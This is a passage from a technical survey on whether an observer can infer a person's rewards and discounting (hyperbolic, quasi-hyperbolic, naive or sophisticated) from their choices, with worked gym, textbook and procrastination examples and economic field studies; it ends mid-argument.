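If the membership lover is naive and discounts by 1/(1 + t), buying is worth 1 to her, because she expects to go home afterwards. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −1. The original agent assigns the same values to these actions, so for any α both people buy, exercise and go home with the same probabilities. Even unlimited data therefore wouldn't let us distinguish a person who fails to exercise from one who only likes buying memberships. Without discounting, the original agent should exercise, for a total reward of 13, while the membership lover should buy the membership and go home,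 for a total of 1.

Between them lies a whole range of people who behave identically. Let b be the reward for the benefits, and keep going home at 0. For exercising to be worth −1 to a member, its own reward must be −1 − b/2. Seen from the start, exercising and its benefits are then worth

(−1 − b/2)/2 + b/3 = b/12 − 1/2.

A naive agent expects to exercise only if this value is positive, which requires b to be above 6. Buying must be worth 1 in total, so the reward for buying itself is 1 minus this value when b is above 6, and 1 otherwise.

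| Benefits (b) | Exercising | Buying | Total for the full plan | Total for buying and going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −16 | −1 | 13 | −1 |
| 18 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward for buying rises as b falls to 6. Below 6 it stays constant, because the agent no longer expects to exercise. Switches like this rule out a simple formula. The plan with the highest undiscounted reward includes exercise when b is above 2 but not when it is below 2.

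These figures hold if the agent expects to make no mistakes later, as Skalse and Abate assume. If it expects its later choices to be noisy, as in the 2016 model, the match is only approximate. With α = 1, the original agent buys with probability 0.68 and the membership lover with probability 0.69. Lowering the membership lover's reward for buying to about 0.95 makes the two identical again.

The membership lover could not be mistaken for a sophisticated agent with the original rewards, because that agent doesn't buy. A different set of reward functions would produce the sophisticated agent's behaviour. A sophisticated agent knows that it will go home after buying, so the reward for buying has to be −1 whatever b is. The full plan then has a total of b/2 − 2. When b = 30, the total is 13 and the agent needs a way to commit itself, but when b = 0, the total is −2 and the agent is right not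 to buy.

### Using the rewards with a different discount function

An observer who only wants to imitate an agent in its current environment can use any reward function that fits. The ambiguity causes problems when the observer uses the inferred rewards with another discount function, for example to predict what the agent would do if it didn't discount. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about this for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents.

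Theorem 9 applies to nearly every episodic problem. It requires only that the agent can influence its chance of reaching some state, other than the end, on its next move. Suppose the observed agent discounts by d₁ and the observer wants to predict one that discounts by d₂. Unless

d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0),

every reward function has a partner that gives the same policy under d₁ but a different one under d₂. Since d(0) = 1, the ratio is simply the weight on a reward one step away. A difference between two softmax policies might be tiny, but the theorem adds something stronger. Unless d₁(1)/d₁(0) equals γ, some partner also has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting at rate γ.

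Skalse and Abate's proof uses a single loan, adding x to the reward for entering a state and subtracting x/d₁(1) from the reward for every action there. They choose the state so that no earlier choice affects the chance of reaching it, so the loan never affects decisions made further in advance.

In the gym problem with x = 14, buying has a reward of 13, exercising −44, going home as a member −28 and the benefits 30. To a naive member, exercising is worth −44 + 15 = −29, which is still 1 less than going home. At the start, buying is worth 13 − 22 + 10 = 1, as before. The policy is the same as under the original rewards, but the full plan of buying and exercising now has an undiscounted total of −1, so the best choice without discounting is to go home at once.

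At an exponential rate of 1/2, which equals d(1), the loan has a net value of zero and the optimal policies agree. Under the original rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to a member, so a member goes home, and buying a membership is worth −1. Under the rewards with the loan, going home is worth −28 to a member and exercising is worth −29, so a member again goes home, and buying is worth 13 − 14 = −1. Since buying has a negative value in both cases, the agent should go home at the start.

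A rate of 1/2 isn't always safe, however. At that rate, the membership lover should buy and then go home. Someone with the original rewards shouldn't buy, because the benefits come two steps after the start, where the exponential weight is 1/4 and the hyperbolic weight is 1/3. No exponential rate gives these two people the same optimal policy, because the membership lover should always buy and never exercise, while someone with the original rewards should buy only if she is going to exercise.

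Theorem 8 covers longer delays. If d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay that can occur in a problem with the given number of states, then there is an episodic problem in which, for every reward function, another gives the same policy under d₁ but a different one under d₂. This second reward function can also give a different optimal policy under exponential discounting at rate γ, unless d₁ is exponential at that rate over those delays.

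The proof uses a fork where the agent can stop at once or walk down a corridor. Skalse and Abate add x to the reward for stopping and x/d₁(t) to a reward t steps down the corridor. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, if x = 1 and t = 3, these additions are 1 and 4. At the fork, both options become worth 1 more to a hyperbolic discounter, but without discounting, the corridor gains 3 more than stopping does. A large enough x, positive or negative, can therefore reverse any undiscounted preference between the two.

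Theorem 8 also covers agents with short planning horizons. If n is at least 1, the agent gives full weight to a reward one step away, as a patient agent does, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply to a comparison between the two. But the gym problem has enough steps for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. With the original rewards, a naive agent with n = 1 turns down the membership but would exercise if someone gave it one. An agent with the same horizon would behave identically if the rewards were −15 for buying, 14 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. The first agent misses a plan with a total reward of 13, while the second enjoys exercise but correctly judges the membership too expensive.

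### Priors and restrictions on the rewards

The theorems prove that a rival reward function exists, but not that anyone has it. Few people enjoy paying for a gym, so buying probably has a negative reward. In the table, this requires b to be above 18, which makes exercising the better plan without discounting. If the observer knows that the fee has a reward of exactly −1, b must be 30.

The naive agent's inconsistency makes this possible. At the start, it gives exercise a weight of 1/2 and the benefits a weight of 1/3. Once it is a member, the weights are 1 and 1/2. Its two choices therefore give the observer two different equations for two unknown rewards. For an exponential discounter, the ratio of the two weights is the same both times, so knowing the fee would not reveal b. The fee would not reveal b for a sophisticated agent that expects to go home either, because the benefits don't affect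 its decision about buying.

A Bayesian observer can put such knowledge into the prior, which is the only basis for choosing between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. Relying on the prior is reasonable when the observer knows roughly how unpleasant a fee is. It is riskier with Fred, the smoker who wants to quit, because the observer may have little evidence of how much he enjoys each cigarette other than how often he smokes.

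Priors that favour simplicity are not based on such knowledge. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, for example, looks for rewards that change as few times as possible. This can be sensible if tastes rarely change, but simplicity in general is a poor guide to what people want. A prior that favours fewer non-zero rewards would give the membership lover, who has two, a higher probability than the original agent, who has three.

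Observers may also choose among the indistinguishable reward functions by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses one convention from econometrics and another from machine learning. Economists commonly set the reward for one reference action in each state to zero. In the gym problem, the natural reference actions are going home in the first two states and enjoying the benefits in the third, which is the only action available there. The result is the membership lover's reward function, which predicts a naive agent's choices in this problem perfectly but leads to the wrong advice about exercise.

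Another approach, taken by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, is to consider only rewards that depend on the agent's state and not on its action. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. When every action has a definite result, the policy of an exponential discounter determines such rewards up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states.

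In a large problem, the policy may contradict the restriction, which would show the observer that the restriction is false. In the gym problem, the policy doesn't contradict it. Suppose the observer assumes that the naive agent gets one reward for being a member, whatever it does there, and another for being in the state after exercise. The only solution is 2 for being a member and −2 for the state after exercise, which implies that exercise makes the agent worse off. For an agent with the original rewards, only the fee and the effort matter, and both belong to actions.

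### Watching the same rewards elsewhere

Data from a different problem can resolve the ambiguity, but more data from the same problem can't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider two exponential discounters who share a reward function but have different discount rates or face different transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, each policy leaves one free number per state, so there are 2n unknowns, and the two policies together give nk equations. If the problems differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. If the two discounters don't share a reward function, the equations may have no solution, which would show the observer that the assumption was wrong.

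*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two problems are too similar for an observer to identify the reward function. This happens if one potential in the first problem and another in the second turn the true reward function into the same alternative. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers two experts in the same surroundings who differ only in their discount rates. The observer has to know both rates. When Yao and colleagues tried to infer the rates too, two experts were not enough.

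These theorems assume exponential discounting, but the idea also works for the hyperbolic discounters at the gym. The observer can again offer a contract that commits the agent to buying the membership and exercising. A sophisticated agent values this contract at b/12 − 3/2. With α = 1, it signs with probability 0.73 when b is 30 and 0.18 when b is 0, so the observer can work out b from how often it signs.

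The observer learns less from the contract when the agent is naive, because a naive agent already expects to exercise if b is above 6. It signs exactly as often as it buys an ordinary membership. The membership lover signs with probability 0.62 and buys with probability 0.73. The observer would need about eighty offers for this difference to exceed two standard errors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch warn more generally that if two problems are only slightly different, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

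With limited data, the observer can hope only for rewards that work approximately in new environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how accurate the inference must be for that. Observing an expert in well-chosen environments reduces the data needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first observe the expert in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then choose the environments that will most reduce their remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, this needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

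A deadline can give an observer some of the information that a second environment would. Just before the deadline, an agent has almost no future to consider, so its choices depend mostly on immediate rewards, while its earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer who knows the final reward can sometimes use this difference to identify all the other rewards, up to a constant, provided they don't change over time. But the method fails if the agent can never return to its starting state, so it fails in the episodic problems that Skalse and Abate study, where an agent can never return to any state.

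### Endless problems and resolute agents

Skalse and Abate consider only episodic problems, partly because an endless stream of rewards can have an infinite total under hyperbolic weights. Backward induction has to start from a last step, and a problem that continues until a coin lands heads has none, even though it is certain to end eventually.

In such problems, a sophisticated agent may also have to choose at random. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can set off towards a reward of 100 that is 29 steps away, or take 1 now and almost certainly face the same choice again two steps later. If it expects always to postpone, setting off now is worth more (3.33 against 3.01). If it expects to set off next time, postponing is worth more (about 4.1 against 3.33). An agent that correctly predicts its own later choices therefore cannot always set off or always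 postpone, and has to mix the two.

Skalse and Abate also don't have an exact characterisation for resolute agents. A resolute agent's action values can depend on the time, but its reward function can't, so backward induction could require two different rewards for the same action, and for some potentials no suitable reward function exists.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for exponential discounting from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones. Rewards can again be identified only up to potential shaping, and rewards in situations that never arise can't be inferred from behaviour at all. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) allows general discount functions, but it works out how an agent with known rewards should act rather than inferring rewards from behaviour.

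## When the discount function is unknown too

An observer who knows how an agent discounts can at least list the reward functions that would explain its choices. More often, the observer has to infer both the discount function and the rewards from the same choices.

### The same two payments at two delays

Suppose an agent takes $100 now rather than $110 tomorrow. If u is the reward it gets from a sum of money, the choice reveals that

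u(100) > d(1) × u(110).

The agent may discount steeply, or the extra $10 may hardly matter to it. The inequality contains only the product of the discount weight and the larger reward, so repeating the offer can't distinguish between these explanations.

Now suppose the agent also chooses between the same payments 30 and 31 days away, and prefers to wait for the $110. Together the two choices give

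d(1)/d(0) < u(100)/u(110) < d(31)/d(30).

For an exponential discounter, the two outer fractions both equal γ, so one can't be smaller than the other. The reversal therefore rules out exponential discounting whatever the money is worth to the agent, so the observer doesn't need to know the ratio in the middle.

The preference reversal doesn't show how steeply the agent discounts, because the values of k that produce it depend on the ratio u(100)/u(110). If that ratio is 10/11, any hyperbolic discounter with k above 0.1 shows the reversal. If it is 0.99, k must lie between about 0.010 and 0.014.

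To measure k as well, the observer can vary the gap between the payments. Write ρ for u(100)/u(110) and s for the gap in days. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent between the payments when the first is t days away, where

t = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) − 1/k.

Suppose the agent is indifferent at 9 days when the gap between the payments is one day, and at 19 days when the gap is two. The extra day moved the indifference point by 10 days, so ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10 and ρ = 10/11. Then 9 = 10 − 1/k, so k = 1. The observer can therefore infer both the discount rate k and the relative value of the payments ρ, provided the discount function is a hyperbola.

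The argument also assumes that $100 is equally useful to the agent on both dates. An exponential discounter whose rent is due today may take the $100 today and still prefer to wait in a month's time. If the observer asks the two questions on different days, the argument further assumes that the agent learns nothing new and becomes neither more nor less patient in between. Many of Wiegand's students did change in patience.

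Noise can also make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per day and α = 1, and values money at its face value. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, it compares 100 with 99 and takes the $100 with probability 0.73. When both payments are a month further away, discounting shrinks the difference between their values to 0.04, so the agent chooses almost at random. If it makes each choice once, there is a 36 per cent chance that it takes the $100 in the first and the $110 in the second, which is the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts. The chance of the opposite reversal is only 14 per cent. Over many repetitions, however, the agent picks the $100 more than half the time at both delays, so the observer should check whether the majority choice changes with delay.

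### Why choices fit any discount factor

Economists have studied the general problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They usually treat softmax noise as momentary likes and dislikes that the agent notices before it acts and that count as part of its reward. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an observer must fix the discount factor, the probability distribution of these likes and dislikes, and the agent's current and future rewards from one reference option. Exactly one set of rewards for the other options then fits the agent's choices.

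This works for every discount factor, so the choices give no evidence for one over another. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the observation that a model of an agent that ignores the future can reproduce the choices of any agent that plans ahead. For example, if the real agent saves for retirement, the model can assume that the agent enjoys putting money in the bank. Knowing that the problem ends on a certain date, or that one of the options ends it, does not help identify the discount factor.

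The two-delay argument avoids this result only because it assumes that $100 brings the same reward whenever it arrives. Without that assumption, the same choices could come from an agent who discounts exponentially but gets extra reward from being paid immediately. An observer always needs some restriction of this kind on the rewards to infer discounting from choices.

### A variable that changes only the future

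The restriction economists use most is an *exclusion restriction*. The observer finds a variable that changes the agent's prospects but not its present reward, and measures how strongly the agent's present choices respond to it. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, collect examples from earlier research. When regulations change a household's future costs but not its present ones, its decisions about buying green technology may reveal how it discounts. Console buyers' responses to the expected quality of future games may also reveal how they discount.

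Another of their examples is the textbook market, where students may think about the resale price. In a simple version, a student decides this term whether to buy a book. Next term an owner can sell the book or keep it, and a student without one has nothing to decide. In some years everyone knows that a new edition will come out next term, which makes used copies harder to sell.

| | No new edition | New edition next term |
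|---|---|---|
| Owners who sell next term | 80% | 50% |
| Value of owning the book next term | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Students who buy this term | 60% | 40% |
| Log-odds of buying | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The second row follows from the first. If α = 1 and keeping the book has a reward of 0, the expected value of being able to choose between selling and keeping is −ln(probability of keeping), which is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in the first column and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 in the second. If r is the unknown reward from buying the book this term, including its price, the log-odds of buying are r + γ × (value of owning it next term). Subtracting one column from the other removes r:

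0.81 = γ × 0.92, so γ ≈ 0.89.

Putting this back into either column gives r ≈ −1.02. The response to the new edition has revealed both the discounting and the reward.

The accuracy of the estimated γ depends on the assumptions about rewards. If lecturers already teach from the forthcoming edition, the old book is less useful this term too, and the observer will mistake part of that effect for patience. The estimate also depends on setting the reward for keeping the book to 0 in both kinds of year. If a new edition makes an old copy worth 0.3 less to someone who keeps it, the difference in next term's value is 1.22 instead of 0.92, and γ falls to about 0.67.

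Abbring and Daljord show that one exclusion restriction may leave several candidates for the discount factor in longer problems, although many economists had assumed that it always determines the factor. Suppose a variable improves an agent's prospects by 1 next period and worsens them by 1 in the period after. The agent's response is γ − γ², which is 0.16 for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. A very impatient agent hardly cares about the improvement, and a patient one cares about it but also about the loss that follows. They also prove that the number of candidates is finite if the observer rules out values close to 1. Some common problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something or when to replace a machine, have only one candidate.

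Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that an exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor, but their restriction applies to the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to judge whether this difference stays the same, and that applied researchers often cite the result as if it were about present rewards. Another advantage of a restriction on present rewards is that data can refute it. For example, if students bought more books when resale prospects were worse, no positive discount factor would fit.

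Observers can also restrict the rewards by assuming a formula for them with a few unknown numbers, as Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) did. Both approaches still assume the noise distribution is known. Abbring and Daljord cite Andriy Norets and Xun Tang's result that, if the observer assumes almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor from 0 to 1 is possible again.

### Separating present bias from ordinary impatience

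Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two unknown parameters, β and δ, but one exclusion restriction gives only one equation. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated agents of this type. In the second-last period, an agent weights the last period by βδ, so an observer can learn only the product from its choices there. To find β and δ separately, the observer needs at least three periods and a second restriction in an earlier period. Two restrictions generally leave a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ.

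In practice, small measurement errors make it hard to separate β from δ. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and the observer measures how strongly the agent responds, per unit of reward, to a change in reward one step away and two steps away. The responses are βδ = 0.665 and βδ² = 0.632. Dividing the second by the first gives δ, and dividing the first by δ gives β. If the measurements are off by 0.02 in opposite directions, the estimate of β can be as low as 0.64 or as high as 0.77, although the estimate of βδ is off by only 0.02. Abbring and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of a three-period problem, where they could estimate βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, even though the data determine both in principle.

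They also applied the method to household purchases of margarine. People tend to stay loyal to the brand they bought last, so a shopper who looks ahead should hesitate to get used to an expensive one. An earlier study of the same data assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which gives a reward four weeks away less than 3 per cent of its full weight. The published paper omits the new estimates because the data owner had not cleared them for release, but Abbring and colleagues report that β and δ were hard to separate in these data too.

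Their explanation is that exclusion restrictions measure how much an agent cares about the future, whereas changes of mind reveal present bias. They recommend looking for preference reversals, as in the two-delay argument, or for people who pay to restrict their own later choices. Their method also requires that the agent correctly predicts its present bias, and doesn't readily extend to naive agents.

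### What procrastination reveals

Researchers have often treated a last-minute finish as a sign of naive present bias, which leads to delay, but people also have good reasons to wait. Suppose someone has to fill in a form today or tomorrow. On each day it will take either one hour or five, with equal probability, and she learns which that morning. If she doesn't discount, she compares today's hours with an expected three tomorrow, so she does it today if it takes one hour and waits if it takes five. Someone with β = 0.5 compares today's hours with half of three, or 1.5, and makes the same choices, as does anyone with β above 1/3.

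Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, turn this into a general result. Their agent has a task with a deadline and a fixed penalty for missing it. Each day the agent draws a new payoff for doing the task, always from the same distribution, then decides whether to do it or wait. The observer doesn't see the payoffs but knows the exact probability of completion on each day, given that the agent hasn't finished yet.

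Heidhues and Strack prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the agent's discounting. The agent has fewer chances left to draw a better payoff, so it becomes less choosy. Conversely, they prove that any pattern of completion probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall can arise under essentially any β and δ. For each such β and δ, one distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated agent produce the pattern, and another makes a fully naive agent produce it. An observer therefore can't learn anything about β, δ or naivety from completion times without knowing something about the payoffs.

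In one of their examples, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8, and the burden of paying varies somewhat differently for each. Their completion probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point every day. On the last day, each pays with a probability of just over 73 per cent if they haven't already.

A researcher who assumes a convenient shape for the payoff distribution will get a definite estimate of β, but it can be far from the true value if the shape is wrong. Heidhues and Strack simulate a time-consistent agent (β = 1) who has five days to finish a task and whose payoffs are uniformly distributed. They give the researcher unlimited data, the true mean and variance of the payoffs, and the fact that δ = 1. The best estimate of β is 0.82 if the researcher wrongly assumes a normal distribution, 0.76 with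 a logistic distribution, 0.63 with a Laplace distribution and 0.56 with an extreme-value distribution, the one behind softmax choice. In some of these cases the fit is so close that the researcher could not detect the mistake from a realistic data set.

The person who waits eight times and finishes at the last opportunity may likewise have been waiting for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack show only that the dates on which people finish aren't enough to establish present bias. They don't deny that it may cause much procrastination.

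One remedy is to ask people, at various points before the deadline, how much they would pay to keep the chance of doing the task later. As the days run out, this chance loses value faster for someone waiting for a better day than for someone who is impatient. The method needs a lot of data. In the five-day example, an observer who knows that the agent is sophisticated and that δ = 1 can only narrow β to between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days the estimate is precise if the observer knows δ, but if δ is unknown, even β = 0.84 still fits.

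### Mammograms and mosquito nets

Field researchers have nevertheless estimated present bias from real decisions. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, asked why many women don't have mammograms. The examination is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, so present bias is a plausible cause. Besides δ and β, their model includes the β that a woman expects her later selves to have, which allows for partial naivety. They report evidence for both present bias and naivety.

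The dispute is about whether choices could reveal these three parameters at all. Fang and Wang used exclusion restrictions and offered a proof that the parameters are identified for almost all data sets. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, argue that this claim is empty. The proof starts from the model having more equations than unknowns, which means that no parameters fit almost any imaginable data set. Fang and Wang concluded that only the true parameters fit the data their model generates, but those data sets belong to the tiny group of exceptions that the theorem doesn't cover.

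Abbring and Daljord give a simple counterexample. Suppose a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three measured quantities all equal a₁ + a₂. This gives three equations in two unknowns, which have no solution for almost any three numbers. By the same reasoning, the model would be identified. But data generated by the model determine only the sum of the unknowns, not a₁ or a₂ separately.

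The comment invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that, based on their own results, the mammography model may well be identified. But those results cover only sophisticated agents, so they don't support the finding that women are naive about their present bias.

In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (2020), Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi study households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets protect against malaria, but people have to re-treat them periodically. Nearly half the households bought none, although people in the area expected malaria to be costly and believed the nets worked. They use people's stated beliefs about the future as the variable that changes prospects but not present reward, and answers to survey questions about time preference as an imperfect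 signal of each household's type.

| Type | Approximate share of households | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | One third | 1 by definition |
| Naive | One half | 0.06 |
| Sophisticated | One sixth | 0.16 |

According to the model, present bias leads households to buy too few nets and treatments, and the resulting malaria costs the median household about four times the price of a net.

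These estimates of β are extremely low. With β = 0.06 and δ close to 1, a household would refuse to give up 1 now unless it expected a later benefit of about 17. Wiegand's students had an average β of 0.97 in choices about money. The settings are very different, but it is hard to believe that present bias alone explains so large a gap. A household that hardly thinks about next year's malaria, or that doesn't trust the seller to return with the insecticide, would also refuse the nets, and a model that omits these explanations might produce a low β estimate instead. If β were 0, the household would be indistinguishable from a reward-myopic agent that considers only the present.

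The exclusion restriction is also questionable, because a family that expects more malaria may sleep better under a net from the first night, which is a present reward. Mahajan and colleagues have an advantage over most field researchers because they asked people what they expected instead of assuming that everyone forecasts correctly. They report that simulations with similar sample sizes recovered the time-preference parameters well. For naive households, though, the general version of their theory gives only a range for the parameters, and a single value requires further assumptions.

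### Telling naive, sophisticated and short-sighted agents apart

Demand for commitment should reveal which agents are sophisticated. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by offering some nets with two later treatments included in the contract. Naive households bought this contract more often than sophisticated ones did. A naive household expects to have its nets treated again, so it has little reason to refuse a contract that includes the treatments. Demand for a commitment is informative only if the commitment has a drawback that a person who trusts her later self would not accept. Mahajan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which many people who chose commitment contracts failed to comply with them, which suggests that these people foresaw only part of their present bias.

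*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) examines what an observer can learn from choices between menus. In the model, which comes from the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person first chooses a menu and later picks something from it under temptation. An observer who ignores temptation can't learn from the later picks what she wanted beforehand, but her choice of menu can reveal it. If she prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and donuts, the donuts must be a temptation, because otherwise an extra option could do her no harm. Milli gives an efficient procedure for recovering a person's preferences from such comparisons. It requires the person to be sophisticated, meaning that she foresees the temptation, since otherwise she would see no harm in the longer menu.

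An observer can also learn about agents that never pay for commitment by asking them what they expect to do. If the observer asks the agents in the gym problem what they would do with a free membership, only the sophisticated one predicts correctly. The naive discounter expects to exercise and the agent with a one-step horizon expects not to, and both are wrong.

People may say what they hope to do rather than what they expect to do. Heidhues and Strack therefore point to contracts that pay differently depending on the person's later behaviour. For example, the observer could offer someone a choice between a small prize for going to the gym next month and the same prize for not going. The prize must be too small to affect whether she goes.

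Varying a procrastinator's deadline adds no new information under Heidhues and Strack's assumptions. The agent's behaviour depends only on how many days are left, so the last ten days of a 30-day deadline look just like a ten-day deadline. They also prove that in this setting even a sophisticated agent with present bias never wants an earlier deadline, so not wanting one is no evidence against present bias.

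Varying the penalty is more useful because it works like an exclusion restriction. It changes what happens after the deadline but not the burden of doing the task today. Suppose four people have δ = 1 and face a penalty P on the day after the deadline. Two have present bias, with β = 0.5, and each day's burden is drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 for them and from 0 to 20 for the other two. On the last day, the people with present bias do the task if its burden is less than P/2, and the others do it if its burden is less than P. All four finish with probability P/20 for any penalty up to 20, so their behaviour on the last day can't distinguish them. The table gives the probability that each person finishes on the day before.

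| Person | Range of costs | P = 10 | P = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 0 to 20 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 31% | 25% |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Horizon of one step, no discounting | 0 to 20 | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 10, the sophisticated person knows she will do the task tomorrow only if it costs less than 5. She expects to lose 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.25 by waiting, gives this half weight, and acts today if the cost is below 3.1. The naive person thinks she will do the task tomorrow at any cost up to 10, so she expects to lose only 5 and acts today if the cost is below 2.5. The person with the short horizon can't see the penalty yet, so she waits.

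The observer needs both penalties. With P = 10 alone, a naive person with β = 2/3 and costs between 0 and 13.3 would look the same as the sophisticated one, on the last day and on the day before. With P = 20, anyone who hasn't finished by the last day is certain to finish then, so foreseeing their present bias makes no difference, and the probability of finishing the day before is β/2. Once the observer knows β, the person's choices under the smaller penalty show whether they are naive. The test assumes that costs come from the same distribution every day and that choices are otherwise free of noise.

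An observer can also combine choices with explicit feedback. In another part of her thesis, Milli tries to infer what Twitter users value from signals such as clicks, likes and replies. She treats one rare but strong signal, such as a request not to see a post, as reliable evidence, and uses it to learn how informative the other signals are. Similarly, Fred's statement that he wants to quit smoking could help an observer interpret his cigarette purchases, if the observer has reason to trust it.

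### What carries over to Bayesian inference

The results on what can't be inferred from choices also apply to a Bayesian observer, because when two sets of parameters predict the same choices, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

The posterior can still make the data look informative when they are not. Suppose an observer studies textbook buyers only in years without a new edition, and learns the exact rates of buying (60 per cent) and selling (80 per cent). Every discount factor fits these rates, given a suitable reward r for buying.

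| γ | Reward r that fits | Posterior, if all r are equally likely at first | Posterior, if r is probably near −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | −1.04 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

In the last column, the prior for r is a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The observer is fairly confident that students are patient, but that confidence comes from combining the data with a belief about what buying a textbook is like. More data from the same kind of year would never change the three probabilities, but data from years with a new edition would, because the three discount factors then predict that 60, 49 and 40 per cent of students will buy.

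If an exclusion restriction leaves two possible discount factors, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior concentrates on both, in proportions that depend on the prior. If the economists' results determine a single value, the posterior concentrates on it as data accumulate, provided the model is right and the prior doesn't exclude that value. The observer must build the restriction into the prior, for example by giving probability only to reward functions in which a new edition doesn't affect the present reward from buying.

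A Bayesian observer can also get a single answer from an untested assumption about noise. In Heidhues and Strack's five-day example, an observer who assumed extreme-value payoffs would become more certain as data accumulated that a perfectly consistent agent has a β of about 0.56. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't show that the data determine a parameter. A better check is to repeat the inference with a different prior and a different noise distribution, and see whether the estimate of β or k changes.

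## Learning the planner from data, and the cost of a wrong model

An observer who assumes the wrong noise model can mistake a consistent person for a present-biased one, and leaving the true explanation off the list of candidates can mislead the observer just as badly. The gym calculation included four kinds of agent and would have divided all the probability among them even if the person resembled none of them. An observer could try to avoid this by learning how the person plans from their behaviour, instead of choosing a planner from a list.

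### Every reward function has a planner that fits

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone can't determine how a person plans. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases. A pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

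Even if the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise, every reward function is compatible with π given a suitable planner. This is because a planner can ignore the rewards and always return π.

The table lists five compatible pairs for the agent that buys a gym membership and then goes home, assuming it makes no slips. Going home has a reward of 0 in the first and last pairs.

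| Planner | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does in each state, 0 for anything else |
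| Reversed: acts as a naive discounter would if every reward changed sign | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefits |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. The reversed pair is at least as troubling, because it implies that the agent enjoys paying and exercising but dreads the benefits. Without discounting, the agent's best outcome under the reversed rewards is to buy the membership and go home, for a total of 1. Under the original rewards, that outcome is the worst of the three, with a total of −1.

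Watching the agent in a second environment can narrow down the rewards when the observer knows the planner, but not here, because an unrestricted planner can respond to a new environment in any way. If the agent exercises when membership is free, the observer can redefine the indifferent planner to do the same.

The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

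### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The corresponding prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program. Their argument that this prior fails has four steps:

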